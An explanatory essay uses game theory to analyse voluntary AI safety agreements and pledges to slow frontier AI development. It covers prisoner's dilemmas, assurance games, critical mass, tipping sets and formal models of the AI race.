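# Tipping points and conditional commitments in voluntary AI safety agreements

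## What are voluntary AI safety agreements, and why might a company break one?

A voluntary AI safety agreement is a set of public promises that AI companies make about how they will limit the dangers of their models. No law or court compels the companies to keep them. The promises range from testing a model before release to halting its development. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal duties.

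By the end of 2026 the debate had shifted from testing to the speed of development. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. In theory any of them could have slowed its own work at once, but their proposals depended on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation, as Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Employees of the same companies had explained why in a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatories according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

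The main pledges and appeals since 2023 are these:

- July 2023: Seven US companies promise the White House that they will test their models for dangers before release.
- Late 2023: Developers publish the first policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, according to Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to write such policies and to withhold any model whose risks they cannot keep within set limits.
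- 2025: Twelve companies publish or update their policies, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
- June 2026: Anthropic becomes the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
- July 2026: "Pacing the Frontier" appears with more than 1,200 signatures and asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).
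- September 12, 2026: The four biggest developers endorse a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: President Trump publishes an accord, signed by executives of six companies, on internal controls, dedicated safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight, as Deutscher reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026).

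None of the accord's four practices limits the pace of development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

### Three kinds of promise

Pledges differ in what has to happen before a company must act. Take an invented developer called Alder.

An unconditional promise binds Alder regardless of what its models can do or what its rivals are doing. An example is "We will spend a tenth of our computing power on safety research this year."

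An if-then commitment depends on what Alder's own models can do, not on what its rivals do. Alder might say, "If one of our models can copy itself onto outside servers, we will stop training it until two independent laboratories have confirmed that our containment works."

A conditional pledge depends on what others do. For example, a company might pledge not to train a model larger than its current one for six months if its four largest rivals do the same and inspectors confirm it. Lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) called for something similar in September, when they asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify.

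Of the three, the if-then commitment has the most developed literature. The term comes from Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023. In the general form he gives, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In his worked example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well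 enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

Nobody can test conclusively whether a model has reached this tripwire, because that would mean letting novices build real weapons. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the dangerous capability. A good score is harder to interpret, so a careful developer acts before the model has clearly reached the tripwire.

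Karnofsky sees the commitment as a compromise between people who disagree about timing. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive can expect to pay for little more than the tests. He is less hopeful about the voluntary version over time, because he does not expect it to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also expects any given capability to become cheaper, which brings in more developers and makes them less likely to all follow the same rules. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes his doubts about self-regulation more telling.

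To protect responsible companies in the meantime, he suggests an escape clause that lets a developer stop following the commitment if someone who does not follow it is close to building more capable models. Alder's conditional pledge takes effect only once enough others join, whereas an if-then commitment with an escape clause applies until an outsider threatens to pull ahead. In both cases, what Alder does depends on what it expects other companies to do.

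### Caution as a public good

If caution by frontier developers makes an AI catastrophe less likely, everyone benefits, including companies that did nothing to reduce the risk. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in September that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs".

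Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company can have reason to spend too little on safety. It has a commercial reason to protect its customers, because they can stop buying or sue. But a serious failure of an AI system may also hurt people who never bought it, and the company pays for only part of that harm, so it spends less on prevention than the harm would justify. Competition reduces this spending further. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company has reason to move money and staff from safety to developing its product faster, so it is less careful when rivals are close behind than it would be if it were sure of winning.

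### Two games with the same players

Game theory represents this reasoning with payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, taking into account everything the player cares about, such as profit, reputation and the danger of a catastrophe. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters in the tables below, unless the text says otherwise.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favorite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be the best outcome for anyone.

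An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given that the others keep it. In other words, the conduct they agreed on is a Nash equilibrium.

Now let Alder and a rival, Birch, each choose between caution and speed. Each cell shows Alder's payoff first and Birch's second. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Birch: caution | Birch: speed |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: caution | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
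| Alder: speed | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder and Birch both promise caution. If Alder believes Birch, keeping its own promise gives it 3 and breaking it gives 5. If Alder thinks Birch is lying, caution gives it 0 and speed gives 1. Speed is better in either case, so Alder breaks its promise whether or not it trusts Birch. Birch reasons the same way. Mutual speed is therefore the only equilibrium, and each company gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been cautious.

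The promise failed because it did not change any of the payoffs in the table. Making it conditional does not help. If Alder pledges to be cautious on the condition that Birch is cautious, then whenever the condition is met, Alder can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking the pledge. The pledge could work only if Birch could see the breach and respond before Alder had gained much from it, and that ability would change the payoffs.

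The second game is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. The only difference from the first game is that a company that speeds ahead of a cautious rival gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it fears an accident that would ruin the winner too.

| | Birch: caution | Birch: speed |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: caution | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alder: speed | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alder expects Birch to be cautious, Alder gets 3 from caution and 2 from speed, so it keeps its promise. If Alder expects Birch to choose speed, it gets 0 from caution and 1 from speed, so it chooses speed too. Mutual caution and mutual speed are both equilibria, and both companies prefer mutual caution. An agreement on caution is self-enforcing here, but each company lacks confidence that the other will keep it.

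How confident Alder must be that Birch will be cautious depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Let p be the probability that Birch is cautious. On average, caution gives Alder 3p, and speed gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Caution is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, caution gives 3p and speed gives 1 + 4p, so speed is better for every value of p.

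A promise can supply the missing confidence, but a company may promise caution while secretly planning to speed. Even in the assurance game, such a company gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival is cautious, so it has a motive to make the promise, and Birch cannot learn much from Alder's words alone. Inspection helps more. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a study of rivalry between states over superintelligent AI, point out that verification works by letting each side see what the other is doing, and leaves the payoffs of an assurance game unchanged. They add that verification can work even when it is far from perfect, since the confidence required is always short of certainty and falls as the gap between the good and the bad equilibrium widens.

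That last step depends on why the gap widens. If mutual caution were worth 9 instead of 3 and nothing else changed, a one-in-eight chance that Birch is cautious would be enough. But if racing became more dangerous for everybody, so that mutual speed were worth −99 and lone caution −100, the required probability would still be one half. Alder's caution would not protect it from a catastrophe that Birch causes.

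### Which game are the developers in?

Axios called the AI companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because all of them may be safer if they slow down together, but any one that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, since in each one mutual caution beats mutual speed and a lone cautious company gets 0. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down. A chief executive's statement that the company would be willing to slow down too is weak evidence of which game it is in, because a company in either game would like its rivals to believe that.

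Researchers also disagree about which game describes the race, mostly in work about states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma model, which it attributes to people who want their own country to race. Katzke and Futerman argue for the assurance game, because a race could end in war or in the loss of control over the AI, and either would hurt the state that was ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the answer depends on how bad each side thinks losing control would be compared with the value of winning. When two states are nearly level and neither fears losing control enough, racing is the only stable outcome. If they fear it more, a mutual pause also becomes stable, though each side still has to trust the other.

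The type of game may also depend on what companies pledge to do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. On that view, companies could keep an agreement about testing but break one about the speed of development.

Both companies may instead prefer to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always take the safe option earn 59 each. Two who always take the unsafe option earn 68 each, multiplied by the probability that their accumulated risk does not wipe them out. Mutual safety is the better outcome only if the chance of being wiped out exceeds about 13%. Companies that put the risk below that figure would have no reason to want an agreement.

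However, an agreement might change the payoffs. Suppose that customers, employees or regulators punish a company that breaks a promise its rival has kept, and that the punishment lowers the company's payoff by 3 points. The 5 in the prisoner's dilemma becomes a 2, and the table turns into the assurance game. Katzke and Futerman think a public statement is a fairly weak way to change payoffs, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could reorder the payoffs of states that believe their survival is at stake. Companies have less to lose than states, but the prize for winning may still be larger than any damage to their reputation. This leaves open which game the developers are in and whether an agreement can change it.

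## When does a critical mass of signatories make compliance self-enforcing?

In the games above, Alder had one rival. With several rivals, some may keep an agreement while others break it, and a company's best choice can depend on how many do each. Schelling (1973) worked out a general theory of such choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The helmets come from a 1969 *Newsweek* story about why hockey players didn't wear them, even after a stick had injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green. One player admitted that this was foolish, but he wore no helmet because the others didn't. He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

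An agreement has a critical mass if, beyond some number of participants, the remaining companies prefer to join and the members prefer to stay. That number depends on each company's gain from complying, which is its payoff from complying minus its payoff from not complying, given how many other companies comply. A company complies if its gain is positive. If the gain is negative when few others comply and positive when many do, the companies are in a many-player assurance game.

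### Five equal companies

Suppose Alder, Birch and three more invented developers, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, agree to slow down. A company that complies gains 3, perhaps because it is less likely to cause an accident that would ruin it, but loses 2 for every rival that does not comply, because that rival takes some of its customers. If m of its four rivals comply, its net gain is 3 − 2(4 − m), or 2m − 5.

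| Other companies that comply (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from complying (2m − 5) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

If nobody complies, a company that started complying would lose 5, so nobody starts. If all five comply, each would lose 3 by breaking the agreement, so nobody breaks it. No other outcome is stable. When one or two companies comply, each does better by stopping. When four comply, each has three complying rivals and gains 1 by staying in. The fifth has four complying rivals and gains 3 by joining, so all five end up complying.

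When three of the five companies comply, the agreement grows to five if an outsider joins first and collapses if a member leaves first. Each member has only two complying rivals, so it loses 1 by complying and would do better to leave. Each of the two outsiders has three complying rivals, so it would gain 1 by joining. If a contract prevents the three members from leaving, both outsiders do better to join, and once they have, nobody needs the contract. The critical mass in this example is three for companies that can bind themselves and four for companies that cannot.

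Suppose next that Elm will never comply. The other four can still sustain an agreement, because each has three complying rivals and gains 1. If Dogwood will never comply either, each of the remaining three has only two complying rivals and loses 1, so the agreement fails.

An agreement in a larger industry could not survive more holdouts. The gain from complying can also be written as 3 − 2h, where h is the number of rivals that do not comply, so it is positive only if h is zero or one. Twenty companies with these payoffs could keep an agreement if 19 of them complied but not if 18 did. Schelling gives whaling as a case of this kind. If enough vessels hunt without limit, restraint is not worthwhile for the others, however many of them there are. A lighthouse, by contrast, needs only enough paying shipowners to spread the cost thinly, and it does not hurt them if others use the light for free.

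An agreement to share the cost of safety research would resemble the lighthouse, but an agreement to slow down is more like whaling as long as holdouts can take customers from the companies that comply. The share of the industry that has signed is then a poor guide to whether the agreement will last, and a steady arrival of new developers could break it even if every existing signatory wanted to stay.

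### Schelling's diagram

The gain determines what each company does, but it does not show how well off the companies are. To show that, Schelling plots the payoff from complying and the payoff from not complying as two lines, with the number of others who comply on the horizontal axis. A company makes whichever choice has the higher line.

Since caution is a public good, suppose that each company's compliance is also worth 4 to every other company, whether or not that other company complies. This raises the payoffs from complying and from not complying equally, so the gain from complying does not change.

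| Other companies that comply (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from not complying | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Payoff from complying | −5 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 |

Both lines rise, but the line for complying is steeper, and they cross between two and three. To the left of the crossing, compliers drop out until none remain, and to the right, outsiders join until all five are in. If no company complies at first, enough of them have to move together to get past the crossing, or "over the hump", as Schelling puts it. After that no one has to force them, because full compliance is "self-enforcing once arrived at".

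A smaller group can also be worth forming. If only Alder and Birch comply, each gets 1, compared with 0 when nobody complies, so they have a reason to sign a binding contract with each other even if nobody follows. They need the contract because either of them would get 4 by breaking it. Two companies are too few to persuade anyone else to join, because Cedar gets 8 by staying out and 7 by joining. In this example, an agreement needs two companies to benefit its members and three to spread.

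The diagram also bears on the dispute about which game the developers are playing. If Dogwood and Elm never comply, the other three can only be in the three left-hand columns, where not complying always has the higher payoff. Yet if all three complied, each would get 7 instead of 0. The three are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the same payoffs make an assurance game for five. Schelling concludes that the two games can differ only in the number of players.

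### Why companies may still end up in the worse outcome

Full compliance and no compliance are both stable, so what a company does depends on what it expects the others to do. If training runs are secret, it may have to choose without knowing how many others are complying. Schelling describes the same problem with concealed weapons. A person may be happy to go unarmed if everyone else does, but cannot see whether others are armed.

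Suppose Alder believes its four rivals will either all comply or all refuse, and let p be the probability that they comply. Alder's expected gain from complying is 3p − 5(1 − p), or 8p − 5, which is positive only if p is above 5/8. Alder could therefore put the chance of full compliance at 60% and still choose speed. If Elm will never comply and Alder has the same all-or-none belief about the other three, complying gains Alder 1 if they comply and loses it 5 if they refuse, so the required probability rises to 5/6.

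Alder might instead have no idea what its rivals will do and treat every value of m from 0 to 4 as equally likely. The average gain is then (−5 − 3 − 1 + 1 + 3)/5, or −1, so Alder again chooses speed.

Game theorists have tried to use such beliefs to predict which equilibrium players will reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the idea of risk dominance. Roughly, one equilibrium risk-dominates another if players who are unsure which to expect would settle on the first. In a two-player game like Alder and Birch's, mutual caution is risk-dominant if caution becomes the better choice for a company before it is 50% sure that its rival will be cautious. In the assurance game above, the threshold was exactly 50%, so neither equilibrium risk-dominated the other.

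van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate the risk with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both be richer if you both accepted, but you would need to be 90% sure of the stranger. They think many people would hesitate even if the two of you could talk first.

For larger groups, Harsanyi and Selten imagine an outside observer who knows that each player expects either all the others to cooperate or none of them to. The observer does not know the probability p that a player assigns to all the others cooperating, so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each of the five companies complies if its p is above 5/8, so the observer gives each a 3/8 chance of complying. A company that shares this forecast expects an average of 1.5 of its four rivals to comply. Its expected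 gain from complying is then 2 × 1.5 − 5 = −2, so not complying is risk-dominant.

Both calculations start from an assumed belief. *Global games and equilibrium selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) developed a way to derive the belief instead, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) extends it to many players. In a global game, each player has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

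To apply this to the five companies, suppose that complying also brings a bonus b, which could be negative, and that each company has its own estimate of b. The gain from complying is then 2m − 5 + b. A company that estimates b to be above 5 complies even if it expects to be alone, and one that estimates b to be below −3 refuses even if it expects everyone else to comply.

A company whose estimate is just under 5 thinks its rivals' estimates are about as likely to be higher as lower, so it expects about two of the four to be above 5 and therefore to comply. With two complying rivals and a bonus of nearly 5, it gains nearly 4, so it complies too. Its rivals can work this out, so a company with a slightly lower estimate can also expect some rivals to comply, and the argument repeats for successively lower estimates. The same reasoning applies upward from −3, with companies refusing because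 they expect too many others to refuse.

The two chains of reasoning meet at the value of b for which a company is indifferent. That company cannot tell how its estimate ranks among the five, so the number of rivals with higher estimates, who will comply, is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. This is the know-nothing belief that gave an average gain of −1. Adding the bonus makes the average b − 1, which is zero when b is 1. Companies therefore comply if they estimate the bonus to be above 1 and refuse if they estimate it to be below 1. Morris and Shin prove this result for players with no prior reason to think one value of b more likely than another, and show that it holds approximately with other prior beliefs if the private estimates are accurate enough.

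Without a bonus, then, the theory predicts that all five companies will choose speed, although they would all be better off complying.

A bonus above 1 reverses the prediction, and so does a penalty above 1 for not complying, since a penalty raises the gain from complying by as much as a bonus of the same size. With a bonus of 2, the gains become −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, averaging 1. A company that expects either all or none of the others to comply now gains from complying if it thinks the probability that all will comply is above 3/8. Two firmly bound signatories are enough to bring in the others, and the agreement survives two permanent holdouts. Universal refusal is still an equilibrium unless the bonus is above 5, so whether a modest reward works depends on companies reasoning roughly as the theory assumes.

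A bonus can come from reputation as well as money. Schelling points out that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball batter whose league requires one does not. Investors might likewise punish a company for slowing down by choice but not for doing so under a common rule.

The value of 1 is a rough guide. The theories that van Damme and Carlsson compare all give the same equilibrium for two players, but they generally differ for more than two. Harsanyi and Selten's method also gives a threshold bonus of 1 in the five-company example, but only because the gain rises linearly. Suppose instead that complying were worth 1 if all five companies complied and nothing otherwise, while refusing were worth a fixed amount. The global-games method would predict compliance if that amount were below 0.2, and Harsanyi and Selten's method would predict it if the amount were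 below about 0.28.

Real companies can also talk to each other. Morris and Shin consider the effect of talking in a two-player version. If each player benefits from the other's cooperation only when it cooperates too, the players can report their estimates honestly and reach the best outcome. But if a player benefits even when it does not cooperate, it wants the other to cooperate in any case and so has a reason to exaggerate. Talk may then help a little, but the players cannot rely on complete honesty.

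AI developers appear to be in this harder position, because each is safer when its rivals are careful. But Morris and Shin expect that players will often do better than the theory predicts because of repeated dealings and institutions.

### Companies with different thresholds

Each of the five companies waits for three others, so none of them goes first. Real companies would differ in how many others they wait for. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the crowd they would have to see join first. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The paper applies the same idea to strikes, voting and the spread of birth control.

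In his main example, 100 people stand in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the crowd is identical except that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one person.

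In general, let F(r) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below r. If a share r is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting in the next round, and the riot stops growing when F(r) equals r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

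Suppose five developers each have a threshold, the number of others that must sign before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the companies sign one after another until all five have joined. If the second company waits for two others instead of one, only the first company signs, even though the average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2.

Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. An agreement that attracts one signatory may have failed only because no company was willing to sign second, even if most would have joined a slightly larger group. Success can also be misread. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September, which could mean that each was waiting for the one before or that all of them were ready to speak anyway.

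He also simulated what happens when people pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. In a crowd where everyone was expected to riot when all had equal influence, the most common result was now a single rioter. Developers probably do not give all their rivals equal weight either.

### Who signs

Suppose that Alder and Birch lead the industry while Cedar, Dogwood and Elm are far behind. Each leader that does not comply lowers the payoff of every complying rival by 3.5, and each follower that does not comply lowers it by 0.5. Every company still gains 3 from complying. If only Cedar complies, it loses 3.5 + 3.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 8, which leaves it at −5, as before.

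If Alder and Birch comply and the three followers never do, each leader loses 1.5 but still comes out 1.5 ahead, so their agreement holds. If Alder and all three followers comply but Birch does not, each of the four loses 3.5 and comes out 0.5 behind, so that agreement fails even though it has twice as many signatories. A firm commitment by Alder alone is also enough to bring in everyone else. Birch then has at most 1.5 to lose, so it joins, which leaves each follower with at most 1 to lose, so the followers join too.

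Heal and Kunreuther (2010) call a group with this power a tipping set. If its members switch to the better choice and stay with it, everyone else's best response is to switch as well. They show that when a player's switch has the same effect on all the others, the smallest tipping set consists of the players with the largest effects. In the unequal industry, Alder alone is a tipping set, and so is Birch. In the equal industry, a tipping set needs at least three companies, and any three are enough.

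The player who can tip the others may have little incentive to do so. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, ten players all start with an old choice, which gives player 1 0.91 points, player 2 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. A player who switches to the new choice gets one point for each other player who has switched. If player 10 switches, player 1 follows because 1 is more than 0.91, then player 2 follows because 2 is more than 1.82, and the chain continues through player 9. No other player could set off the whole chain by switching alone. But player 10 ends up with 9 points, less than the 9.1 it had before, and if it switches back, the others follow in reverse order.

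When everyone has switched, each player gets 9. The first nine are much better off, but player 10 started with 9.1, so it has no reason to switch or to stay switched. Once the others had followed, though, any one of them could afford to keep player 10 from switching back by paying it slightly more than 0.1. If the leading AI developer is in player 10's position, the cheapest way to an agreement may be to compensate the company that already has the most. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) proposes tipping sets of countries as an alternative to negotiating a single global agreement on emissions.

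### When no number of signatures is enough

All of these agreements can work because the gain from complying becomes positive once enough others comply, or once the right ones do. But the gain may never become positive. If complying made each of the five equal companies in the earlier example lose 1 instead of gain 3, and each still lost 2 for every rival that did not comply, the gain would be −1 − 2(4 − m), or 2m − 9, where m is the number of rivals that comply. This is negative even when all four rivals comply.

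| Other companies that comply (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from complying (2m − 9) | −9 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

Each company's caution is still worth 4 to each of the others. If all five comply, each gets 4 × 4 − 1, or 15. If none do, each gets 0. All five would gladly sign, but any one of them would get 16 by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone would not help. A penalty of 2 for not complying would make full compliance stable, because each company would then gain 1 by complying rather than defecting. Even then, a single permanent holdout would bring that gain back down to −1 and end the agreement.

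The gain from complying can also fall as more companies comply. Schelling observes that the more other whalers limit their catch, the more whales there are for a vessel that does not. Similarly, the more AI developers slow down, the larger the lead that one developer could win by speeding up. If the gain were −1 − m, each new signature would make the agreement harder to enforce, because the penalty needed to make a company comply would rise from above 1 with no complying rivals to above 5 with four.

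## Does the race between AI developers have a tipping point?

The examples so far used invented payoffs, and small changes to them turned one game into another. Formal models of the AI race instead derive the payoffs from assumptions about speed, profit and danger. Restraint is an equilibrium in only some of these models. Only a few have a tipping point, where a pledge could move companies from one equilibrium to another.

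### Early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, where capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

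Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth se to it on average. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so the teams stop cutting at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they take full precautions.

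With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, which raises the chance to 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions.

Restraint can therefore be an equilibrium, but the race has no tipping point. For any given μ, e and n, the teams settle on one safety level, so there is no second, safer equilibrium that a pledge could move them to. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other. In the first example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams can see each other's capabilities, because a leader takes fewer precautions when its rival is close behind.

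In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: more trust, a larger reward for mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. Trust and payoffs also reinforce each other, since a company is easier to trust when others can see that it has more reason to cooperate. They did not quantify these effects, and they noted that the pressure to race may be mild, because companies that enter a market late often do better than the first to arrive.

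*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to a simulated race between AI companies. Companies meet in pairs and gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, but a company that wins this way may lose everything in an accident. When the chance of that accident is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though companies would earn more if all of them were safe.

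Most of that range is a prisoner's dilemma. Against a safe rival, a safe company gets half the prize, while an unsafe one gets the whole prize 1.5 times as fast if it avoids an accident. Safety is the better reply only if 1.5 times the chance of avoiding an accident is below 0.5, so the chance of an accident must be above 67%. Between 67% and 78%, the companies are in an assurance game, but they tend to end up in the worse equilibrium.

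Pledges helped when someone punished the companies that broke them. If two companies pledged to develop safely and one then cheated, the other company or an outside institution could slow the cheat's development. In the lower part of the range, the most successful strategy was to pledge, develop safely if the other company also pledged, and punish cheating. When punishing hurt the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies pledged and then cheated. It isn't clear who could slow a real frontier developer this way.

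*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion, at least for countries. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, pausing makes a country less secure whatever its rival does, so racing is the only equilibrium. But the formula leaves out any disaster that would also hurt the winner, and the main dispute is whether such a disaster is likely enough to restrain the leaders.

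### Two companies that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes such a disaster in its model. Two companies, again called Alder and Birch, each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, where 1 means racing. They can see each other's capabilities and change speed at any time.

A safety threshold marks how capable an AI can be before it becomes dangerous, given what safety researchers have learned. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold, but once either is above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any moment. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which this happens, so a hazard of 0.10 a year means roughly a 10% chance of disaster in the next year. Pacing means both companies advance at speed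 g and stay exactly at the threshold.

Alder's own racing makes its profit grow at rate α, and Birch's racing makes Alder's profit shrink at a smaller rate, β. Each company's profit grows at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Both companies discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose the companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate q is worth 1/(r − q) today. Pacing is therefore worth

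P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Profit grows faster in a race, but the hazard works like a higher discount rate, because a disaster may wipe out later profit. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, racing is worth

R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each company gives up when both slow from 1 to g. Pacing is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is at least that large.

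For example, let g = 1/2, α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and r = 0.25, all per year. The required hazard is then 1/2 × 0.10, or 0.05 a year. Pacing is worth 5 times a company's current annual profit, while racing is worth 4 times that profit if the hazard is 0.10 and 5.9 times if it is 0.02.

Pacing can be an equilibrium if P is at least as large as R, because a company that broke away would soon have a racing rival. If R is larger, either company would do better by breaking an agreement to pace, because a company that races forever is sure of at least R. Such a company is always at least as capable as its rival, so it faces the same hazard as in a mutual race, and a slower rival can only raise its profit.

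Whether racing is an equilibrium depends on a separate condition. Suppose Alder is slightly ahead and Birch will race whatever Alder does. Alder can still avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to the speed of the threshold until Birch catches up. But because Birch doesn't slow down, Alder gives up growth of (1 − g)α instead of (1 − g)(α − β). Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. Below that, racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

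The two conditions divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

These results apply to companies that choose their speed based only on current capabilities and the threshold, not on earlier events. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs hold with λ replaced by an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

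The middle region has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when each company's progress hurts the other more. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would be 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 would move from the middle region to the one where only pacing is an equilibrium. Safety researchers can therefore make restraint easier even if the hazard stays the same, because companies that pace would give up less growth.

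The companies count a disaster only as lost profit. With a hazard of 0.02 a year they prefer to race, even though racing makes a disaster certain eventually, after 50 years on average. A company that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace.

### Where a pledge could matter

The paper does not model pledges, but its results suggest that one would be useful in the middle-hazard region, where it could help companies reach the better of two equilibria. In the low-hazard region a company would break a pledge to slow down, and in the high-hazard region companies have good reason to slow down without one.

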